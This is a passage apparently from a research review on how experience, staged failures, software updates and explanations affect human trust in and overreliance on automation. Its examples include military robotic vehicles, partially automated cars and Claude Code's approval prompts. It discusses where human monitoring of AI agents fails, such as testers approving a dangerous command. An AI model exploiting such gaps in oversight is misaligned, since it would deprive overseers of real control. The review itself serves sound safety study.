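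A crew needed 70 of 100 points to qualify on an engagement. The four robotic vehicle crews qualified on 23 of 28 engagements. Three crews scored 600 or more out of 700 overall, while the least experienced crew scored 299, mainly because it was slow to find and engage targets.

Trust was much lower than one might expect from these scores. The soldiers who drove the robotic vehicles rated them an average of 1.57 out of 7 for trustworthiness and 1.86 for safety. The gunners' ratings averaged 3.50 and 3.67, still below the neutral score of 4. Trust in the cameras and other equipment for seeing around the vehicle averaged between 26 and 52 out of 100, depending on the soldier's role, and individual ratings varied widely. Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training.

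The scores measured how quickly crews hit targets, and crews that did much of the work by hand could score well with little help from the autonomy. High scores are therefore consistent with low trust, and they are poor evidence that soldiers underestimated the autonomy.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that trust was low because the technology was at an early stage and completely new to its users. More practice with the same vehicles should have raised trust if the problem was unfamiliarity, but if the vehicles were immature, it would mostly have confirmed the soldiers' doubts until engineers fixed the faults.

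The details favour the systems' immaturity as an explanation. The displays had technical problems, and the systems did not always make clear what had gone wrong. For safety reasons, the vehicles could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode, so soldiers in a hurry had a good reason to drive manually. The drivers, who dealt with the driving autonomy directly, also trusted the vehicles less than the gunners did. Unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain this difference, but only eight soldiers filled the two roles, and their jobs differed in other ways.

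The gunners also rated the autonomous driving low, at 2.00 out of 7, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues think the drivers may have influenced them. If so, reputation influenced the gunners as it did the pilots, but in the opposite direction.

Brewer and colleagues expect that better reliability, together with training and hands-on experience, will probably improve soldiers' opinions. That is plausible, but the exercise did not test it. Testing it would require following the same soldiers while engineers improved the vehicles, and ideally giving another group equal practice on the unimproved vehicles. The low ratings may have been accurate, in which case training soldiers to trust these vehicles more would have been a mistake.

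The Air Force case is not enough to conclude that hands-on experience works better with pilots than with soldiers, because the two groups' situations differed in too many other ways. The pilots received a system that had been developed for decades and acted only when they could not, while the soldiers had a prototype and a manual alternative that was often faster.

### Programmers and software agents

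Software agents offer much larger samples. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code for its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how those users' behaviour changed with experience. At the time, the program asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

According to Blockchain News, new users in the study let the program run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the program), compared with about 5% for new users.

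The two trends may be parts of one change. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once the user turns approval off, interrupting is the main way to step in. These users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The figures do not show whether they caught more or fewer mistakes as a result.

The approval figures also do not show that experience caused the change. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably liked the program more, or had different work for it, from the start. The program also improved over those months. Anthropic says part of the shift may have come from people adjusting the settings to suit their preference for more independence as they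 got to know the program.

More automatic approval would be overreliance only if users gave up checks worth making. That depends on how often the program errs, how much harm the errors do, and how many a person would catch. Much routine approval seems to catch very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. They are more critical of larger decisions, and reject 39% of the plans the program proposes.

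Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), people as attentive as these testers would review about 7,400 requests for each dangerous one they stopped. A programmer who switched off approval for routine work and used the time to read the plan carefully might be relying on the program more appropriately than before.

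The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, a change in which it has a commercial interest. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a click on "approve" as proof of supervision. Some checks are still worth making, and an experienced user who lets the program delete files from a company's live database without looking may well be overrelying on it, even if the last 700 sessions went well.

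Usage figures will be harder to interpret because new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default since 14 August 2026. A user who runs the program without approving each action may never have chosen to do so.

### Which features of experience matter

The amount of experience seems to matter less than its content. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work showing that an average person's trust stabilizes with repeated use of the same automation. Once a crew's trust has stabilized on flat ground, another 50 flat trips will change it little. General experience with similar machines may not help much either. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people directed simulated drones in a search for disaster survivors. Those with previous drone experience did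 not perform significantly better. But only five people had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators, too few to rule out a useful benefit.

Variety has some experimental support. In the same experiment, the system's suggested flight paths alternated between good and poor every three minutes without announcement. Participants relied more on the advice when they reported higher trust in it. In another study, fighter pilots worked with simulated drones, one of which was unreliable. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, told PsyPost for *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* that they found no evidence that bad experiences with one drone lowered pilots' opinion of the others, but that the result needed replication.

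These results suggest that operators who have seen both good and bad performance can trust some systems more than others. It is probably easier to remember that one drone is unreliable than to notice that a familiar truck has become unreliable because the ground has changed. To notice this, the truck's crew would need trips on both kinds of ground, and perhaps someone to point out the difference. Whether seeing failures also prevents complacency is a separate question.

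The consequences of an event affect how much people learn from it, sometimes unhelpfully. Participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment partly forgave wrong advice that did no harm, so people may learn less from a near miss than they should. A dramatic rescue can have the opposite effect, impressing far more pilots than one event statistically justifies. Test teams can correct for both by discussing near misses as if they had ended badly and by telling operators how many attempts a success came from.

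Operators also need to find out whether the system was right. Yang and colleagues told participants after every trial whether their final answer was correct, which made it easy to judge the advice, but an operator in the field may never learn this. A driver may experience a correct decision as a fault, as with the cable across the forest track. If the truck passes within a few centimetres of a mine, the crew may count the trip as a success. None of these experiments compared people who saw outcomes with people who did not, so the case for showing outcomes depends on reasoning and on what pilots said about watching Auto-GCAS work. Showing them takes little extra work, though, if the test team already records what the truck detected, because it can show the crew the recording the same evening.

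## When does familiarity lead to too much reliance, and what prevents it?

If every trip goes well, showing a crew the outcome of each one will teach it little about failure. A long run of good trips may also make the crew less likely to notice a bad one. Researchers call this complacency, meaning that people monitor or check an automated system less than they should.

### How success can reduce checking

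*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how complacency might develop. Each time a system gives correct advice, the operator trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. With a reliable system, skipping a check rarely does any harm, which encourages the operator to skip the next one. Seeing a failure makes the operator check more, and Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

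In one experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve or sensor broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and offered to manage the fault. Participants could check the diagnosis against readings, such as gas flows, before accepting it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Among participants who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 accepted it after twenty.

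A longer run of success did not lead to more errors, although trust rose during the longer session. But that session lasted only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually take months or years to develop in real work.

Operators can sometimes check less without making a mistake. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, participants gradually looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they still looked at more than 90% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. This seems a sensible way to save effort. A test team therefore has to decide what a crew ought to check before calling it complacent.

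People can also check without taking in what they see. Of the 88 students, 11 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Five of the 11 had called up every reading needed to identify the error, but four of those five could not correctly recall the readings. They would probably have looked attentive on eye tracking. Manzey and colleagues found the problem by stopping the simulation and asking participants what they had seen. A test team could do the same with a truck crew in a simulator.

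Professional experience does not seem to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in both novices and experts, which practice alone did not remove. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for people's attention. A truck crew tested without its usual radio calls and map reading may therefore look more attentive than it will be in service.

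Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots used an aid that identified where ice was forming on their aircraft. Pilots with the aid made more correct decisions than pilots without it when the aid was right, and fewer when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the wrong advice. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do.

### What a clean record can prove

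If a truck fails on 1% of its trips, and one trip does not affect the next, the chance of completing 50 trips without a failure is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%, so most crews would see no failures in a 50-trip trial. Over 300 trips, the chance of seeing none falls to about 5%.

A crew that has seen no failures can also estimate how unreliable the truck might still be. If the true failure rate per trip is *p*, the chance of *n* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate.

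| Trips without a failure | Chance of this if the truck fails on 1% of trips | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 6% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

After 50 trips without a failure, the crew's experience is still barely consistent with a truck that fails on 6% of trips. This upper limit applies only to trips like the ones the crew has made, so trips without a failure on flat ground put no limit on the failure rate in the mountains.

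The calculation assumes that the crew would notice every failure. Some failures are obvious, but others, such as a truck passing too close to a ditch in the dark, do no immediate harm and are noticed only if someone checks. A crew that checks one trip in five would notice such a failure on only 0.2% of trips, and would have a 55% chance of noticing none in 300 trips. As the crew checks less, the truck appears more reliable, which gives the crew another reason not to check.

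Pooling experience helps prevent too much reliance. If 20 crews make 50 trips each, the truck will fail about ten times, but about 12 of the crews will see no failure. If an army records all the failures and shows them to every crew, each crew can learn from 1,000 trips instead of 50. F-16 pilots already depend on shared experience in this way for their collision avoidance system. But hearing about a failure may have less effect than seeing one.

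### Drivers after a month with partial automation

Cars offer some of the best field evidence on how attention changes as people get used to automation. Partial automation controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, has studied partial automation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by lending people cars fitted with cameras.

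Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, studied ten people who drove a Volvo with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were at first about as likely to disengage with the automation as without it. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start.

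*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. A journal published the work in September 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the research, so the groups drove with different versions. The table shows the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on activities such as using a phone, operating the car's screen, eating or grooming.

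| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in the two earlier groups were at first more attentive with Pilot Assist than without it, and later less attentive. This is consistent with drivers being cautious while the system was unfamiliar and then relaxing. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The group from before the updates is essentially the one in the 2021 study, so its result is not an independent replication. In weeks 3 and 4, that group used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total, and the group between the updates used it for about 36 minutes. The increase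 on this combined measure was statistically significant only for the group between the updates.

Selection may also explain part of the increase. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried the system cautiously and then decided against using it. If so, the later figures would come disproportionately from people who were comfortable with it.

The drivers who joined after both updates spent almost a third of their Pilot Assist time on other activities from the beginning, so a month of familiarity cannot explain it. They did more highway driving than the others, and their steering assistance stayed on in more places. Their training had also emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. The study cannot separate these influences, but it would be unwise to begin a trial by promoting the automation.

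The evidence is mixed. Reagan and colleagues describe research in which drivers who had used partially automated cars for six weeks had a higher mental workload with the automation than when driving manually. Their workload with the automation had fallen over the six weeks only on a simple stretch of highway. It is unclear whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall, because the car's assistance may make up for some of the lost attention. But in a simulator study that Reagan and colleagues cite, drivers busy with something else failed to recover from an unexpected failure of the automation, despite instructions to watch for one.

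Many cars use reminders to keep drivers attentive. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 first-time users of partial automation who drove a Tesla for a month. The car's Autopilot system monitored drivers by measuring the force they applied to the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message, then added beeps, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

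The researchers recorded 3,858 reminders over 1,233 trips with Autopilot. Drivers learned to respond faster, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the month. But they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and set off more of the initial reminders. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminders became unpleasant. A test team that counted only escalated reminders would have concluded that these drivers were becoming more attentive.

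Mueller and colleagues find the results somewhat encouraging, because drivers who can learn a safeguard's timing could also learn safer habits from a better safeguard. Another approach is to keep the driver involved. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars that allow small steering corrections without switching off the automation were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are survey answers, and people who like to steer may prefer such cars in the first place.

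### Letting trainees see the system fail

The simplest remedy would be to warn people that the system can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing failures works better. They trained 24 engineering students (and later excluded one) on a version of the life-support simulation. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenters told the students about these misses to make sure they knew.

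In the 100-minute main session, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults. It then gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
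| Share of relevant readings checked to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

People who experienced missed alarms in training were much better at noticing the first missed alarm in the main session than people who had only been warned about them. The groups did about equally well at noticing the second, presumably because the people who had only been warned had by then experienced a miss too. The training therefore helped by letting people have that first experience where it did no harm. With only about a dozen people in each group, smaller effects could have gone undetected.

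The training did not make participants check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, where wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. Participants evidently judged the aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately. Similarly, a truck crew that has seen the truck miss an obstacle may still accept a bad route from it. Lee and See would count this as good specificity, but it means training takes more work. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each automated function and the ways it can fail.

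Manzey and colleagues later found that one failure can have a lasting effect. The aid gave half of their 88 participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 who had seen the earlier failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the other 44. Both studies used students in a simulator for a few hours, so it is unknown whether one failure would keep a truck crew alert for months.

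*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* mentions returning control to the operator from time to time as another way to prevent complacency. A crew might drive one leg of each day's route by hand, which would also help the drivers keep their skills. In the earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants whose aid only advised them got better at stabilising the life-support system by hand, but those whose aid carried out the work for them did not.

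### Staging failures in a test

A test team can stage failures to train crews as well as to measure how they respond. For example, it might feed the software a false position on one trip and have the truck propose a route over a weak bridge on another, so that each crew experiences at least one failure of each important function.

A staged failure tests whether the crew will miss it, so it must not endanger anyone if they do. On a real truck, the team needs its own way to stop the vehicle, such as a remote brake, and should leave the truck's last-resort safeguards switched on. It should also choose failures that develop slowly enough for someone to intervene, and test the others in a simulator.

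These limits affect what the crew learns. If the crew sees only slow, harmless failures on the real truck, it may conclude that most of the truck's failures are like that. A crew that knows about the remote brake may rely on the person holding it to watch the truck. And once a crew expects staged failures, it will probably pay more attention than on a normal delivery, so its detection rate is likely to be higher than in service. Spreading a few staged failures over several weeks of ordinary work would give a more realistic rate.

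The crew may also learn to distrust the truck too much. Suppose the truck really fails on 1% of trips, crews driving by hand fail on 5%, and the team stages failures on 5 of 50 trips. If the crew concludes that the truck fails on 10% of trips, it will prefer to drive by hand. Over the next 1,000 trips, driving by hand would lead to about 50 failures instead of 10.

The team can reduce this risk by telling the crew afterwards which failures it staged, why it chose them and how often such failures happen on their own. Telling them may not be enough, because Bahner and colleagues found that experience had effects that a warning did not. The team should also allow time for ordinary trips after a staged failure. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they lost after one early failure.

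People who had seen an early failure did not check less as their trust recovered. Over the whole session, they looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among people who had not seen one, and they did not take significantly longer to check. Extra caution had very little downside in that task, but it could be a much bigger problem for a truck crew if it led them to take the wheel repeatedly when nothing was wrong. A test team can find out whether this happens by counting unnecessary takeovers before and after the staged failures.

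### When an update makes experience out of date

What an operator learns about a system applies to the version they used. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied updates that make an AI system more accurate overall but introduce errors where users have learned to trust it. A related paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who, after using an AI system for a year, has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients.

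An update could then cause harm, as in this invented example. Out of 500 elderly and 500 younger patients, the old version gives wrong advice on 10 elderly patients and 80 younger ones. The doctor accepts the advice on elderly patients without checking, but checks the advice on younger patients and catches three-quarters of the errors. The new version is wrong on 40 elderly patients and 12 younger ones.

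| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI system | 91% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Uncaught errors, elderly patients | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Uncaught errors, younger patients | 20 | 3 | 12 |
| Total uncaught errors | 30 | 43 | 22 |

The more accurate version causes more harm until the doctor learns to check its advice on elderly patients instead. The doctor's experience causes the problem, so a newcomer who checked everything would do better. Updates can also lead to disuse. If engineers fix a truck's performance in forests, crews that learned not to use the autonomy there may keep driving by hand.

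Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility with the old version as the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. They found that standard machine learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. To improve compatibility, they train the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Developers can set the size of this penalty, and a larger one makes the update more compatible but usually less accurate.

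A single compatibility score can hide the problem. In the doctor's case, suppose the new version makes 30 new errors, all on elderly patients, and the old version also made the rest of the new version's errors. The new version would then get 880 of the old version's 910 correct cases right, a score of about 97%. But all 30 new errors would be in cases the doctor does not check. Developers therefore need to know where the new errors are and what the operators have learned to trust.

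One way to take account of this is to fit updates to individual users. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, found that this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. Personalized updates would be awkward for an army, because each truck might then behave differently. Soldiers could not easily switch trucks, and test results from one truck could not easily be applied to another.

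The driving studies show that updates are common and that users may know little about them. After the 2017 update to the Volvos, the steering assistance stayed on in places where it had previously dropped out, such as tunnels and some curves. The dealer's paperwork contained little information about what had changed, and a researcher noticed the difference on a test drive. During the Tesla study, the cars ran 12 versions of the operating software.

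Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a crew can collect. A crew that makes 50 trips a month and gets new driving software every month will never have more than 50 trips with the current version. Even if all 50 trips went without a failure, the crew could not rule out a failure rate of almost 6% from those trips alone. Earlier trips still count if engineers can show that the update did not affect how the truck drives, but this may be hard to show for a retrained AI model.

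Retesting every update with full crews would be too slow, so the test team can start by running the old and new software on the same recorded and simulated trips, without crews. It can then list the cases that only the new version gets wrong, sorted by conditions such as terrain and light. If none occur where crews normally rely on the truck, a short briefing may be enough. Otherwise, the team should bring operators back. The Department of Defense's manual provides for repeat operational tests, and new errors of this kind would be a sensible reason to run them.

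The retest should include crews with long experience of the old version, because only they have habits that might now be wrong. The team can tell them what has changed, ask them to predict what the truck will do in several situations, and then stage one of the new failures to see whether they catch it. Testing new crews as well would show whether any difficulty comes from old habits or from the new software. If an urgent security fix cannot wait for the retest, commanders can restrict the autonomy to conditions where both versions behave alike, and lift the restriction once crews have practised with the new one.

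## Do explanations from the system help, and does experience change their effect?

Practice teaches a crew mainly about the conditions and software version it has practised with. Explanations might fill some of the gaps. A crew that knows why its truck slows down on gravel could guess what the truck will do on loose snow without having seen it there. Whether explanations help in this way depends partly on what they explain.

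### Three kinds of explanation

Take a surveillance drone that is following a river and suddenly turns east.

- An explanation of one action gives the reason for that turn. The operator's display might read "Turned east: mast detected 400 m ahead".
- General transparency concerns how the system makes such decisions. In a briefing before the flight, the operator might learn that the drone takes the shortest route that stays 200 m from any obstacle on its radar, and that the radar cannot pick up thin cables.
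- A record lets other people trace the decision afterwards. The drone's log might hold the radar readings, the routes the software compared, the software version and the operator's commands. With it, an investigator could establish that the "mast" was a flock of birds.

The first two are often called local and global explanations. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) stress the difference between them in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The record serves accountability, which requires someone to justify what happened. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, also separate an explanation from the interface that presents it, since an operator can be shown the same facts as a chart, a table or a sentence.

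A briefing can warn the operator about cables before the drone encounters one. A message about a single turn comes too late for that, but it can help the operator decide whether to overrule the turn. The record mainly helps investigators and engineers, unless someone shows it to the crew.

An explanation of one action can also be wrong. Developers often generate it with a separate method that estimates which inputs mattered most to the decision, and this estimate may miss the real cause. They can check it by replacing the highest-ranked inputs with other realistic values and measuring how far the software's confidence in its decision falls. If the drone would still turn east after someone deleted the mast from its radar data, "mast detected" was not the reason for the turn.

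### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included tests of their explanations on people.

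The true share is probably higher. The search looked for words like "user" or "human" just before words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so it would usually miss abstracts that mentioned only a "user study" or "participants". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users.

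The tests that do exist are often weak. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers used college students as participants, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many measured little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable. A pilot or soldier could find an explanation clear and still follow bad advice because of it.

### What DARPA's programme measured

DARPA planned its programme in 2015 to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) recommends asking users whether an explanation satisfies them and measuring how well they understand the system, whether their trust and reliance are appropriate, and how well the person and the system perform together. DARPA's literature review likewise recommends judging the person and machine as one unit. It also suggests asking users to predict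 the AI's decisions and then interviewing them to learn what mental model they have formed.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a summary of the programme's results by its managers. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

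That last result is encouraging about overreliance, but in other experiments explanations made it worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from AI systems that were about as accurate as the people themselves. The advice improved people's decisions. Adding explanations did not improve them further, and it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

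General transparency can have a similar drawback. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A test team that measured only how well people predicted the model's estimates would have missed this problem.

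### Charts or conversation for a drone's security alerts

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to military work. It used software that looks for signs of cyberattack in a drone's data traffic and flight readings. Fifty-seven people with a background in AI checked the software's verdicts on 20 past alerts. The software was right about 14 and wrong about 6. Participants gave a first judgement, used whichever interface they had, and then judged again.

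A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard that showed which readings contributed most to the verdict, how each reading generally affects the chance of an alert, and the smallest change in the data that would have produced a different verdict. They could also alter the readings and watch the verdict change. The last third could get the same information by asking a chat assistant, which ran the analyses and summarised the results in prose.

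| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgements that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first judgement | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first judgement against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final judgements | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces made people more accurate, because the software was right more often than they were. The interfaces also made people much more likely to give up a correct judgement when the software was wrong. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. The dashboard group beat that by only 4 percentage points and the chat group by 1.

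Participants rated the chat assistant's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two about equally. A team relying on these ratings would have chosen the assistant. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the assistant's smooth prose made it easier for participants to accept its verdicts without checking the underlying data.

The difference between the two interfaces is less certain than it appears in the table. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three groups, but did not report a test comparing the two interfaces. Several of their test statistics also look large for groups of 19 people whose scores varied so widely. The participants were not drone operators and had a short tutorial and one practice trial, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who know the software well.

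Two features of the design made the task harder than real work might be. The researchers made the software's stated confidence unrelated to whether it was right, so that nobody could use it as a shortcut. They also chose alerts on which the software was wrong 30% of the time, compared with about 19% on its ordinary test data. If it had been wrong less often, agreeing with it more would have led people into fewer mistakes.

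### Why the results differ

Explanations do not always increase overreliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system gave advice, which was wrong for four of the students. For some participants, it also highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted its prediction. These explanations made no detectable difference to how often the 298 people in the analysis accepted wrong advice.

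Participants who had to give their own answer before seeing the advice had about 58% higher odds of accepting wrong advice. Earlier research had suggested that answering first would protect people. The result is awkward for test teams that use the reliance ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, because those ratios require a first answer.

The order also changed how explanations affected trust. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, those with explanations trusted the system slightly more than those without (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). Among people who saw the advice immediately, those with explanations trusted it slightly less (3.09 against 3.25). Spillner and colleagues think such interactions may explain why earlier studies of explanations and trust contradict each other.

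Another reason is that some explanations help people catch mistakes more than others. The simulated system always listed the facts in favour of its prediction, so both wrong and right predictions came with supporting evidence. This kind of explanation gives people a reason to agree but little help in deciding when not to. According to Visser and colleagues, much of the research on explainable AI has focused on getting people to use good advice and neglected the problem of too much trust.

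In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people find the exit from a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer to a hard maze much easier to check. Paying people for correct answers also affected how much they overrelied. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it.

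For the self-driving truck, this suggests showing the driver a camera picture with a box around whatever made the truck brake. The driver can quickly see whether the box contains a boulder or a shadow. A message such as "obstacle detected, 92% confidence" is just as quick to read, but the driver has to search the whole scene to check it.

### What practice might change

Practice could make explanations more useful, because an operator who has seen hundreds of them knows what a normal one looks like and may notice an odd one. It could also make them less useful, because operators may stop reading explanations that have always been fine, just as they stop checking a reliable system. They may also find explanations of familiar things tiresome. Mueller and colleagues point out in the DARPA review that explaining something a person already understands can wrongly suggest that they have missed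 something.

Few experiments directly test whether experience with a system changes the effect of its explanations. Spillner and colleagues found that previous experience with AI made no difference to reliance, but they asked only whether people had used any AI system before. Using a chatbot for years, for example, doesn't teach someone how a particular truck behaves on ice. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

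In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students decided whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. At first, they expected the detector to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

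Knowing why a detector errs is useful if it changes when people rely on it. A student who learns that shadows can fool the detector could check more carefully in pictures with shadows. But the same information can also lead the student to excuse new mistakes and give them less weight. A test team that tells a crew why its truck missed an obstacle should therefore also tell the crew how often this happens and under what conditions. Otherwise the explanation may reassure the crew when it should make them more careful in conditions such as dusk.

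Transparency may also change what people learn from repeated use. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, observed that greater transparency may reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to reject a system after repeated false alarms. For example, if a system has separate alarms for "possible obstacle" and "probable obstacle", and the possible ones mostly turn out to be false, the crew has less reason to ignore the probable ones than if all the alarms were the same.

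Trust also settled with repeated use in the study by Yang and colleagues, so the timing of an explanation probably matters. A crew that learns the difference between the two alarms on its first day can interpret each later alarm correctly, but after three months without that explanation it may already be in the habit of ignoring both. Nobody seems to have tested this, but such explanations are easy to give early in a programme.

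In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was either fairly accurate or less so, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract. People trusted and followed the accurate system more. Reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and trust in the accurate system grew. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the system was accurate.

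This result is more encouraging than that of the drone experiment, because a more natural style of explanation did not make poor advice more persuasive. But every participant received some kind of explanation and worked through the same number of cases. The experiment therefore shows how trust develops when people have explanations, but not whether explanations affect a practised operator differently from a new one.

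### Tutorials built from failures

Practice and explanation can also be deliberately combined. In 2011, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein, who both later worked on the DARPA review, proposed a type of user guide that takes people through examples of where software works, where it fails and why. Visser and colleagues describe other researchers' similar recommendation to show people a system's typical failures, performance history and limits so that they don't trust it too much.

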